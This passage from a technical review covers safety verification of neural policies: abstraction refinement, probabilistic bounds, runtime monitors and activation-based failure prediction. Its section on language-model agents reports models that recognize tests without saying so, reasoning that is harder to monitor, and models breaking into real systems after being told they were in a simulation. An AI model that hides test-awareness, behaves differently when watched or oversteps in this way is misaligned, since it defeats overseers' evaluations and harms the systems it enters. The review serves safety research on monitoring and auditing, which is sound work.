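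2. For each variable, ask a solver whether the network's choice stays the same when this variable and all those already marked irrelevant move up to a fraction ε of the way toward the failed state. If it does, mark the variable as irrelevant. Otherwise, mark it as relevant.
3. Repeat with different values of ε to find the smallest one that leaves at least one relevant variable. Add predicates only for the relevant variables.

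Suppose the braking robot's candidate run fails at (3, 1), where the policy brakes, and the witness is (6, 0), where it accelerates. Ordinary witness splitting adds one predicate about distance and one about speed. The solver can prove that speed has no effect on the policy's choice, so the new method adds only the distance predicate.

The researchers also varied whether to split each variable at the witness, halfway to the failed state, or at the fraction ε, which estimates where the network changes its choice. For comparison, they included a method that uses only the most sensitive variable and another that picks both the variables and the split points at random. They ran every method ten times on each of 18 policies, and at least one method succeeded on 16 of them.

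| Variables used for new predicates | Policies on which this was fastest |
|---|---|
| Those that VeriX marks as relevant | 7 |
| All that differ | 5 |
| Only the most sensitive | 3 |
| A random selection | 1 |

The explanations sometimes helped a lot. They cut the average time for one eight-block policy from about 13,000 to 4,200 seconds when both methods split at the witness, but raised it for one four-block policy from about 1,400 to 10,000 seconds. On nine policies, the times for all methods, including random selection, were within an order of magnitude of each other. Running times also varied widely between repeated runs of the same method. Vinzent and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly the best.

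The explanations reduced the number of predicates that came from the network's choices, from 27 to 11 for the eight-block policy. However, the total for that policy stayed at 62 because the loop added more predicates about the environment, and the number of rounds rose from 36 to 52. The robot example suggests one way this can happen. An explanation of the policy correctly discards speed, but the safety proof needs speed, so the loop has to add it back later.

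Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to directly testing whether interpreting a policy makes it easier to verify. Its evidence against interpretability is weak, though, because the explanations identified input variables rather than internal features or human concepts, and the networks were tiny. The researchers suspect that their tasks are too small to show much difference between methods, since even random choices did fairly well. Saarland University's list of Vinzent's publications includes the study only as a workshop paper, and the group returned to plain witness splitting in its 2026 method.

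### Bounding the probability of failure

If an agent's actions have random outcomes, a small chance of failure may be acceptable, so a single unsafe path is no longer enough to reject the policy. If the limit is 10%, a counterexample is a set of unsafe paths whose probabilities add up to more than 10%.

This allows a new kind of false alarm. Suppose two unsafe paths begin in the same abstract state and each has a probability of 6%, for a total of 12%. If real runs can follow one path only from concrete state A and the other only from concrete state B, the probability of failure is 6% from either state, so the alarm is false even though both paths are real. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann therefore test whether the paths can all begin in the same concrete state, both in the environment alone and under the policy. If they can't, the verifier adds predicates that separate the starting states.

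The abstract graph gives an upper bound on the worst-case probability of failure because it contains every real run, and the real runs found so far give a lower bound. The method refines the graph until the two bounds are at most five percentage points apart.

The researchers changed the tasks so that random events affect safety, for example by letting blocks drop onto the table. Of the 16 completed analyses, six narrowed the probability of failure to a range at most four percentage points wide, such as 37% to 41% for a four-block policy after 18 seconds and 27% to 30% for a six-block policy after about four hours. The other ten showed that the probability of failure was at least 95%.

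Ten of the 16 unfinished analyses, including those of all four Transport policies, established only that the probability was between 10% and 100%. In eight of the 32 cases, the verifier had to collect more than 10,000 unsafe paths for a single counterexample, which suggests that listing paths one by one won't scale to much larger tasks.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) presents a different method, for policies that themselves choose actions at random. The method uses sampling to decide which abstract states to split, based on how uncertain their bounds are. It bounds the probability of failure only over a limited number of steps, whereas the Saarland method covers runs of any length.

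### Fixing the predicates before training

If the network takes the same action throughout each abstract state, it no longer causes false alarms. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, achieve this by choosing the abstract states before training. They divide the range of each variable into intervals and give the network only the intervals. For example, a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 becomes "position between 0 and 0.2, velocity between 0 and 0.02". The verifier can then run the network once for each abstract state instead of analyzing it with a solver. This makes larger networks practical, and two of the four networks in the study had hidden layers of 300 to 500 neurons.

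The number of abstract states is now the main limit. The verifier needed two seconds and about 1,100 abstract states to prove that a pendulum stays within 90 degrees of upright. It needed 19 minutes and 1.3 million abstract states to prove that an underpowered car eventually reaches the top of a hill. For a pole on a cart and a line of four cars, it stopped after 10 million abstract states, which took between four and six hours. It had found no violation, but it hadn't covered every reachable abstract state, so neither system has a safety proof.

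Jin and colleagues set the interval sizes by hand. Smaller intervals improved the policies on some tasks but increased the number of abstract states to check. A grid of intervals also can only approximate a relation between variables, such as d ≥ v, using many small boxes. Refinement can add such a relation as a single predicate.

Other methods verify the policy during training and use the results to correct it. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes earlier versions of this approach as difficult to deploy, inefficient and hard to interpret, and adds a step that interprets the policy as it trains.

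Planning research includes a related task called predicate invention, in which a program learns predicates that a planner can use to find plans. These predicates describe when an action is possible and what it achieves. The usual aim is to make planning succeed, which is a looser requirement than proving safety. A verifier could still use invented predicates as auxiliary predicates if its solver can evaluate them, because a poor one can't make a proof false. Jain and colleagues consider it important for work on tree policies to generate features automatically and extend verification to handle them.

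### Starting from human concepts

Refinement and interpretability have almost opposite strengths as sources of predicates:

| | Refinement | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a proof | A solver can use each predicate directly | A solver must also work out which states activate the feature |
| Relevance to safety | Each predicate comes from a failed attempt to prove the property | A feature may have nothing to do with the property |
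| Readability | Single inequalities are often clear, but a proof may contain over 100 | Features have short labels, which may be wrong |
| Size of networks studied | At most 64 neurons per hidden layer in the Saarland tests | Large language models and driving planners |
| Formal model of the environment | Needed to find predicates and to prove safety | Needed only to prove safety |

Refined predicates also become harder to read as paths get longer. In the robot example, d ≤ 0 becomes d ≤ v − 1 when traced back one step and d ≤ 2v + 1 when traced back two. These still have simple meanings, but a condition traced back through ten steps of a larger task may not.

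A hybrid method could start from human concepts and let refinement add whatever is missing. The theory allows this, since the proof by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann that the loop ends with a verdict holds for any initial set of predicates on the state variables. The 2026 method is already a minimal hybrid, because it starts from the unsafe condition, which a person has to write.

Starting with a larger vocabulary of good predicates could save time by letting the verifier skip the early rounds, when there are few predicates and each call to the solver is slow. For one unresolved eight-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, the loop completed only five rounds in 12 hours and reached 14 predicates. The one successful eight-block proof needed 64 predicates. In 2022, handwritten vocabularies did lead to safety proofs for eight blocks, but only after the researchers had tried many sizes.

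The initial concepts could also be a burden, because each additional predicate can double the number of abstract states and the loop never removes one that turns out to be useless. For the braking robot, starting with both "near" and "crashed" can reduce the number of refinements from two to one, but the finished proof doesn't need "near".

None of the Saarland studies compares the same loop with and without initial human concepts, so they don't measure how much time those concepts save. Jain and colleagues added a hand-designed variable to Transport, the number of packages to the left of the truck, and found that it helped in training safe policies. But they gave it to the policy as an input and didn't test whether it made a better predicate. The study with VeriX tested explanations inside the loop rather than at the start, and its mixed results give little reason to expect a large gain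 from knowing what the network responds to. Concepts that describe the environment, such as "room to stop", look more promising because most of the false alarms in the safety proofs came from the environment.

For now, the concepts would also have to be simple. The Saarland tools accept only linear inequalities on the state variables and combinations of those inequalities. They could use "near" if it means d ≤ 3, but not a read-out that detects a person in a camera image. To refine such a predicate, the verifier would have to work out what must be true before a step of the robot's motion for the predicate to hold after it, which requires a formula for how the image changes when the robot moves.

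## Agents whose environment has no formal model

Every proof about whole runs so far has relied on premise 5, that a verifier can bound what may happen next. For the braking robot and the planning tasks, someone wrote down exact transition rules. Nobody can write such rules for a robot arm that works from camera images in a kitchen, or for a language-model agent that reads web pages, runs programs and exchanges messages with people. Researchers instead estimate the transitions from recordings, check each run while it happens, or look for warning signs in the policy's activations. These methods can reveal many failures, but they can't prove that no run will fail.

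### Graphs estimated from recorded runs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) builds a graph of abstract states from a policy, a set of recorded transitions and an estimate of the future reward from each state. The method first groups the recorded states by the action the policy takes. It then splits the groups by yes-or-no facts about the state, each time choosing the fact that makes the most difference to the estimated reward, and stops when no remaining fact makes much difference. Each arrow from one group to another has a probability, which is the share of recorded transitions from the first group that end in the second.

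They tested this on a simulated workshop in which an agent makes an item out of other items. With 15 items, there are 32,768 states. Given transitions from only 10% of the states, the method was right more than 93% of the time about which facts matter to the agent in a given state, and given 80%, it was right 98.7% of the time. The graphs stayed small as the workshop grew from 32 states to more than a billion. But when outcomes were partly random, predictions of the agent's actions became steadily less accurate for steps further in the future.

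One reason is that each probability is an average over a group of states. Suppose we record one step of the original braking robot from each of the nine states in which it is near the obstacle but has not crashed. Only (1, 2) leads to a crash, so the arrow from "near" to "crashed" gets a probability of 1/9. If that probability applies at every step, the chance of a crash within ten steps is 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%. The true chance is about 11%, because a robot that survives the first step cannot crash later.

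A missing arrow is a more serious problem. If the recordings miss even one step of an unsafe run, the run's path through the graph has a gap, and the soundness argument for predicate abstraction fails. This is why the graph drawn from the braking robot's usual run looked safe. Farooq and Iqbal's drone model has the same weakness because it also relies on recorded runs. More data makes a gap less likely but can't rule one out unless someone knows how rare a possible transition can be, and dangerous transitions are often among the rarest.

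Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, try to compensate for such gaps by searching for failures. They cluster recorded states into a graph and describe each cluster with human-defined predicates, such as "near the start" or "left of the risk area". A second network estimates the future safety cost of each action, and clusters with a high estimate count as unsafe. Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models, then tests whether the agent has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe cluster. If the test fails, Storm returns a readable path, such as moving northeast from the start and then east into the risk area.

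If Storm finds nothing, the search runs the policy in a simulator, starting from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. It measures how unfamiliar each state is by how much the outputs of five networks trained on the recordings differ. When a state looks familiar, the search alters it slightly to make it less familiar. It reports a violation when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

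In each of three tasks, Storm found between 5 and 11 violations. With a budget of 100 runs, the search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a navigation task. These counts depend on the learned risk estimate, and the agent might never reach some of the altered states by itself. The search is still useful because an engineer can replay each case and check whether it is a real failure.

Le and colleagues then added a "shield", which switches to a backup policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm no longer found any violations in either task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task. This is direct evidence that an estimated graph can make an unsafe policy look safe.

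If Storm finds no violation, the paper does not treat this as proof of safety. But it treats any violation Storm does find as certain, which is too strong because a violation in the graph can be a spurious counterexample. The clusters also match the policy only loosely. In the navigation task, 83% of clusters preserved the policy's action, compared with 51% in the maze and 37% in a task about insulin doses.

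The paper also offers a theorem that the probability of missing every violation is at most δ. The theorem assumes that each unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster with a high risk estimate. It also assumes that the risk estimate is accurate within a fixed error for every state and action, and that the five networks fail to recognize unfamiliar states with probability at most δ. Recordings alone can't establish the first two assumptions, so the theorem mostly restates premise 5. The method also can't yet handle agents that work from images.

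### Checking a property during a run

A runtime monitor checks whether the agent's current run satisfies a property. It needs no transition rules because it observes each new state instead of predicting it, but its predicates must be computable from camera images.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines these predicates by example. An engineer supplies one or more reference images, and a pretrained encoder turns them into target embeddings. The predicate is true when the embedding of the current image is close enough to at least one target. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) combines such predicates using "not", "and" and temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually".

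For the rule that a predicate must always be true, the monitor computes

ρ = min over t of (ε − δ(z_t))

Here z_t is the embedding at time t, δ(z_t) is its distance to the nearest target and ε is the threshold. The run breaks the rule if ρ is negative. In one example, the targets show an object that the robot has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, then 0.403, then 0.427. The last value exceeds the threshold, so ρ is about −0.02 and the monitor raises an alarm at the frame where the robot grasps the object.

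Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set the threshold, both of which require recordings with correct labels. One picks the threshold with the best F1 score. The other uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on past examples into a guarantee about new ones. For each of n calibration runs, they find the frame in which the concept is true but the distance is largest. They sort these n distances and take number ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, that is the 37th smallest. The guarantee is then

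P(the distance is at most ε in every frame where the concept is true) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is over the random draw of the calibration runs and one new run. These runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new policy, camera or building could break this condition. The guarantee also doesn't ensure 90% reliability on a particular kind of run, such as runs in poor light. If those make up less than a tenth of all runs, the monitor could fail on every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

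The guarantee covers misses but not false positives. That suits a rule such as "never come close to the obstacle", where a miss is the dangerous error, but not "always keep the object ungrasped", where a false positive can hide a grasp. Raising the threshold above 0.427 would make the predicate "not grasped" miss fewer frames, but the monitor would then overlook the grasp in the example.

On a simulated car, the predicates agreed with the car's true position in more than 96% of frames. Their F1 scores were lower, at 0.80 to 0.85, because the car is rarely at the places the predicates describe. The conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered recall for the zone the car must avoid from 0.94 to 0.92.

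On recordings of real robot arms, ETL recognized the phases of a task with an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model. ETL got the order of the phases right in four of five recordings. In a simulated block-sorting task, its F1 score was only 0.59. Kapoor and colleagues note that the method depends on the encoder separating the relevant concepts, which an engineer can't assume.

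*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses predicates about physical quantities. A network estimates from images how far each safety condition is from failing, for example how much clearance remains in front of a vehicle. The monitor subtracts a calibrated margin from each estimate to get a lower bound, and certifies the condition as safe if the bound is at least 0. With an estimate of 3 and a margin of 0.8, the bound is 2.2, so the monitor certifies the condition as safe.

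Such bounds are easy to combine. The value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, the value of "A or B" is the larger, and the value of "A throughout the last 16 steps" is the smallest value of A over those steps. If every individual bound is correct, the bound for any rule built this way is also correct. An engineer can therefore calibrate all the bounds together once and write new rules later without retraining the network.

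The guarantee depends on how the engineer calibrates the margin. A random-moment guarantee means that the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − α at one randomly chosen time in a new episode. A whole-episode guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the bounds are correct at every time in the episode. The whole-episode guarantee is much closer to a safety property, which must hold at every moment.

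The table gives results for α = 0.1, with the margin calibrated separately for each rule. The crossroad is a simulation with a robot and pedestrians, and the Waymo data come from real traffic. Rules A, B and C are conditions that must hold throughout the last four steps.

| Rule | Steps where it holds | Steps certified safe, random-moment | Violations wrongly certified, random-moment | Steps certified safe, whole-episode |
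|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, front clear for 16 steps | 100% | 87.4% | | 36.5% |
| Waymo, front clear for 16 steps | 100% | 85.5% | | 40.7% |
| Waymo, rule A | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| Waymo, rule B | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Waymo, rules A, B and C together | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For rule A, the monitor with the random-moment guarantee met its 90% target but certified almost a third of the violations as safe. The guarantee means little here because the rule holds in 96% of steps, so even a monitor that always reported "safe" would be right more than 90% of the time. The whole-episode monitor certified no violations as safe in these tests, but it also failed to certify many safe steps, and for the three rules together it certified no safe steps.

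Hoxha and colleagues compare this monitor with one that estimates only the current values and combines them over time. The second monitor has an easier prediction task, but its margin must cover the worst error at any step in the period. For the 16-step crossroad rule, its random-moment margin was 2.25, compared with 0.56 for the first monitor. With the whole-episode guarantee on Waymo data, however, the second monitor did better, certifying 65.5% of steps for the same rule.

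The Waymo images are small overhead views drawn from recorded positions, so the test leaves out much of the difficulty of using a vehicle's own cameras. Calibration also requires the true physical values, which an engineer has to measure by other means.

### Warning signs inside robot policies

A correct alarm can still come too late to prevent a failure. For example, when the robot with motion blur fails to brake at (3, 2), a monitor for "room to stop" doesn't raise an alarm until (1, 2). The alarm would have to come at (3, 2) or earlier to be useful, but choosing a predicate that does this requires knowing or predicting what the robot will do next. Monitoring therefore still needs premise 5 if the alarm is supposed to prevent the failure.

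Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured how often a robot policy's activations give a warning of failure in time. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. To find the point of no return in a failed run, they restored saved simulator states and let the policy try again from each. The point of no return is the first tested state from which the estimated chance of success is at most 10% and stays that low for all later tested states.

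They trained a simple predictor on SAE features averaged over the previous 40 steps. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance). Before the point of no return, the AUROC was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The next table shows the results for alarms on runs not used in training.

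| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median warning before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these settings would be good enough as the only safeguard. The lowest threshold interrupts most successful runs, and the highest misses two-thirds of the failures that the robot could still have avoided.

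Individual features can look much more convincing. Of the 30 runs where feature 480 was strongest, 29 failed, often with the arm almost motionless near a pot. Of the 30 runs where feature 1578 was strongest, 28 succeeded. But the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove and in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy. A feature that recognizes moka pots would therefore predict failure without representing anything that goes wrong. The top runs for feature 480 span four tasks, which makes this explanation less likely for that feature, but the study's baseline doesn't take the task into account.

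Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what happens when a feature becomes active. They tested whether the descriptions could identify which new video clips activated the feature. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. One description, of an open gripper approaching a pot, scored 0.42, worse than chance. They didn't steer any features, so the study doesn't show whether the features that accompany failure cause it.

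Ahmed and colleagues built their failure monitor from features whose names had passed a test on new episodes. For each feature, the monitor tracks whether it is on, how much of the time it has been on recently, and how often it switches on or off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the risk score, and three high scores in a row trigger an alarm. In simulation with π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used all the activations.

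These figures are much better than those of Rogers and colleagues, but they measure something different. The median alarm for π0.5 came 10 steps after the failure had begun, so the monitor mostly detects failures instead of predicting them. Such alarms may come early enough to stop a robot before it does damage, but the study doesn't measure whether the robot could still have recovered.

The results were weaker on a physical robot, where the main monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. Both confidence intervals include chance performance. A variant the researchers had chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Operators ended failing attempts after about two seconds, which left the monitor little to detect.

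Because the score is a sum, the monitor can report which named features contributed most to it. If "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, it reports that the policy is about to close the gripper too early. Such reports could show an engineer what to fix, which a single risk score can't. But when a language model used them to diagnose 48 OpenVLA failures, it named the right type of failure in only 15. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of concepts.

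The steering tests matter if someone wants to correct the robot instead of stopping it. In OpenVLA, steering a named motion feature usually moved the arm by 5 to 22 centimeters within 20 steps. Raising other features by the same multiple, or adding random directions, had little effect. In π0.5, steering had the reverse effect, so a controller that selected features by name would push the arm the wrong way, though a monitor that only reads the features would be unaffected.

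Some newer policies predict future images as well as actions, so they contain a kind of environment model. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) used SAEs to compare seven robot policies and found the clearest signs of prediction in those that generate a predicted future before choosing an action. Such predictions could give a monitor more warning, but they only estimate what will probably happen and don't bound what could happen.

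### Audits and monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent's environment includes software, websites and people, so it is even harder to model than a kitchen. The safety property is also harder to define. For example, whether the agent deceives the user depends on what it represents as true, which no sensor can measure.

Developers usually monitor these agents by reading their outputs and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why this may become less effective. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to its system card. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations could catch some of what the text leaves out.

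Lindsey's update, published on December 3, 2026, also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a full account of how a network works, now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Both teams now put more effort into finding particular problems, which doesn't require the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for.

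One of the new tools translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original. The design resembles an SAE, with a passage of text in place of the list of active features.

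Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but didn't say so. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognized a test. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods. They also gave the tool to automated auditors tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These auditors did better than those without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

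Free text has a large advantage over a fixed vocabulary because nobody has to think of the concept in advance. A probe for "this is a test" is useful only after someone suspects that the model recognizes tests, whereas a free-text description can include this concept without anyone looking for it. Free text can also express relations such as "the user wants a different answer from the one the evidence supports", for which an SAE may have no single feature.

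The disadvantage is that a description, unlike a predicate, doesn't show whether an unmentioned concept is absent. If the read-out for "person ahead" is off, the predicate is false, but if a description doesn't mention a person, there may be no person or the first copy may have described something else. Training also rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. In principle, the two copies could learn wording that helps the second rebuild the vector but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

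A developer can turn descriptions into a predicate by adding a rule, such as having a second model answer yes or no to "Does this text say that the situation is a test?" The read-out then consists of the model that writes the description, its settings and the second model, and changing any of these changes the truth conditions. If the first model samples its words at random, the same activation can get different truth values on different runs.

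Ahmed and colleagues combine text with a fixed vocabulary in the opposite order. Their language model writes each note only from a record of which named features were on and when, and its instructions forbid it to mention any other concept. If a feature never came on, the model must write that the policy did not represent the concept, rather than that the concept was false. It always produces the same note from the same record. Such notes are easier to check than free descriptions, but they can't reveal a problem that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

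The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, comes closer to using a fixed vocabulary. It applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts there as tokens, the words and word pieces that the model uses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly by filtering out spurious tokens. A developer could set a threshold for a token such as "test", but a word is less specific than a statement, and "test" might appear because the model recognizes an evaluation or because it is writing software tests.

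Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The tools also help explain incidents after they happen. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after testers told the models they were in a simulation. Judging such a case depends partly on whether the model believed the testers, which may not be clear from its actions alone.

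The error rate of these read-outs is harder to measure than it is for robots, because nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, whereas an engineer can check "person ahead" by looking down the corridor. Researchers can train a model to have a known hidden flaw, as in the auditing benchmark, and count how often a tool finds it. This gives an error rate for planted flaws, but flaws that arise in ordinary training may look different in the activations.

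## What makes a vocabulary adequate for a safety claim

Whether a vocabulary is good enough depends on the claim. "Room to stop" was enough to prove that the braking robot never crashes, but no one could use it to prove that the robot ever reaches its destination. A complete safety claim has four parts: the harm H, the set S of situations in which a run may begin, the number of steps T and the highest acceptable probability p. It states that

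P(a run that starts in S reaches H within T steps) ≤ p

If the claim is that something never happens, p is 0 and T has no limit. A vocabulary is adequate for the claim if it meets six conditions:

1. The vocabulary can express the harm.
2. It separates safe futures from unsafe ones, which is premise 4 of the argument from features to safety.
3. Its read-outs are accurate where errors matter.
4. The evidence covers the situations in the claim.
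5. The predicates keep their meaning after retraining and on new inputs.
6. The people who rely on the claim can understand it.

Any one of the six conditions can fail while the other five hold, as the example of a driverless forklift shows. The forklift works from camera images, and its operator claims that it will not injure anyone in the warehouse.

### Harm outside the vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary includes "the forklift touches a person", and a verifier proves that this never happens. The proof would still be correct if the forklift turned and its load knocked a box off a shelf onto a worker, injuring them.

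Adding the predicate "a falling object hits a person" would fix this case, but someone has to think of it first. Interpretability may not help, because a policy that ignores the shelves behind it may have no feature for a loose box. The engineer would then have to define the predicate another way, such as with sensors on the shelves.

### Keeping safe and unsafe futures apart

Suppose the forklift needs 6 meters to stop with a load and 3 meters without one, and the vocabulary describes the distance to the nearest person but not the load. If someone steps out 5 meters ahead, the empty forklift stops in time and the loaded one doesn't, even though every predicate is correct and has the same truth value in both cases. A sound verifier has to report a possible collision, even if loaded forklifts never enter aisles where people walk. An estimate from recordings would average the two cases, so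 it would underestimate the risk of collision on a day when the forklift is always loaded.

For a claim that harm never happens, condition 2 holds exactly when some collection of abstract states contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and has no arrow leading out of it. If such a collection exists, no run can leave it, so no run is unsafe. Conversely, if the abstract graph has no unsafe path, the abstract states reachable from the start form such a collection. The vocabulary therefore needs only one boundary that no run crosses, and doesn't have to separate every safe state from every unsafe one.

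Without a formal model, an engineer can only look for counterexamples to premise 4. One way is to take pairs of simulator states with the same truth values, run the policy many times from each and compare the failure rates. A large difference shows that the vocabulary merges states it should separate. If no pair differs much, there may still be counterexamples among the pairs that weren't tested.

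The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Handwritten vocabularies have passed the exact test on some planning tasks, but SAE features of the robot policy OpenVLA separated upcoming failures from successes only moderately well.

### What different groupings preserve

State abstraction theory is about which states an agent can treat as one without losing something important. It usually describes tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the rules for grouping states into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five of them. The table compares three common rules with predicate abstraction.

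| States share a group if they have | What this preserves | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The same best action | The best decision in each state | Where that decision leads |
| The same long-term value for every action | Decisions and values | The chance of harm, if other rewards make up for it |
| The same rewards and the same chance of moving to each group, for every action (bisimulation) | Values, and the chance of reaching each group | The difference between a harmful state and a safe one, if their rewards and transitions match |
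| The same truth values, with an arrow for every possible transition (predicate abstraction) | Every real path, so a proof that no path is unsafe | Precision, because some paths in the graph are not real |

Bisimulation preserves the exact chance of harm if no group contains both harmful and harmless states and the agent chooses its actions based only on the group. A safety proof doesn't need this much precision, because it only has to show that the chance of harm is below a limit. If one state leads to harm with a probability of 0.01% and another with 0.02%, bisimulation separates them even if both are well within the limit.

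A vocabulary can preserve the value of every action and still merge states that differ in safety. Suppose that in state A, "go" takes the forklift on a long route that always succeeds and earns 99 points. In state B, "go" takes a short route that earns 100 points 99% of the time, but 1% of the time the forklift hits someone and earns 0, so the average is also 99. If "wait" is worth 90 in both states, every action has the same value in A as in B. An agent can then merge the two states without losing any reward, even though "go" has no chance of hitting someone in A and a 1% chance in B.

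This limits what Raman and colleagues can show about safety with their bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² on lost value, where ε is the largest difference in an action's value within a group. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because an agent that plans with groups carries errors from one step's estimate into the next, so it can misjudge an action's value by up to ε/(1 − γ). When it chooses between two misjudged actions, it can lose up to twice that amount. The other factor comes from adding up these losses over all later decisions, each weighted by γ relative to the one before.

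An engineer could make value measure safety by setting the reward to −1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Each state's value would then be the negative of the chance of harm, with later harm counting for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps away would count 37% as much as an immediate one. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 0.001, ε would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even then, the guarantee would apply to the best policy that the concepts allow, and the forklift may be running a different one.

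### Selecting concepts with an integer program

Raman and colleagues use the same theory to choose concepts automatically. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and earns a reward at positions 1 and 3. With the concept "even position", the agent can tell exactly when to move. The concept "position divisible by 3" groups position 1, where the agent should stay, with positions 2 and 4, where it should move. The agent earns 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

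Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection, chooses at most k concepts from a longer list. For every pair of states s and s′, it computes D, the largest difference between the values of the same action in the two states. An integer program, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers, then solves

minimize Σ D(s, s′) · (1 − Y(s, s′))

where Y is 1 if at least one chosen concept differs between the two states and 0 otherwise. The program therefore pays for each pair it merges, and pays more when the difference matters more.

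With a quarter of the available concepts and perfect predictions, the method beat the best of three simpler selection rules by 159% in CartPole, 28% in MiniGrid, 44% in an insulin-dosing task and 5% in the video game Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In bird classification, 80 automatically chosen attributes gave results within 0.6% of those from 112 attributes that people had picked.

For a safety claim, an engineer could replace D with the difference in the chance of harm. But a program that minimizes the total difference across unseparated pairs may leave the most important pair unseparated. Suppose there is room for one more concept. One candidate separates 1,000 pairs of states whose risks differ by one percentage point, which reduces the total by 10. The other separates a single pair in which one state is safe and the other always leads to a collision, which reduces the total by 1. The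 program picks the first candidate, so the vocabulary still can't distinguish the safe state from the one that leads to a collision.

Raman and colleagues prevent this with a constraint that requires the program to separate the most different pairs first. They prove that the program finds the smallest possible ε under this constraint. They relaxed the constraint in their experiments because it was too pessimistic, so the theorem doesn't cover the results above. The program also considers only states from recorded runs, so a dangerous state that never occurred in them has no effect on the choice.

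### An error budget for read-outs

The third condition concerns the kinds of errors a read-out makes. The forklift's read-out for "person in the aisle" could be right in 99.9% of steps, but with almost all its errors involving people crouching behind a pallet, just where the forklift is about to go. An engineer therefore has to work out how much each kind of error adds to the risk.

Suppose a verifier has shown that, with perfect read-outs, the chance of a collision is at most 0.1% per run. A run lasts 100 steps, and the real read-out errs in at most 0.1% of steps. As with the disagreements between the drones' networks and their decision trees, the errors add up over the run, because the forklift acts as if its read-outs were perfect until the first error:

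P(collision) ≤ 0.001 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.101

The total is about 10%, and the read-out accounts for 99% of it, so halving the verifier's bound would barely change the result. Reducing the read-out's contribution to 0.1% would require an error rate of one step in 100,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent, correctly labeled steps with no errors. Read-outs in the studies of game-playing agents and robots are often wrong in several percent of cases, which would make this bound larger than 100% and so useless.

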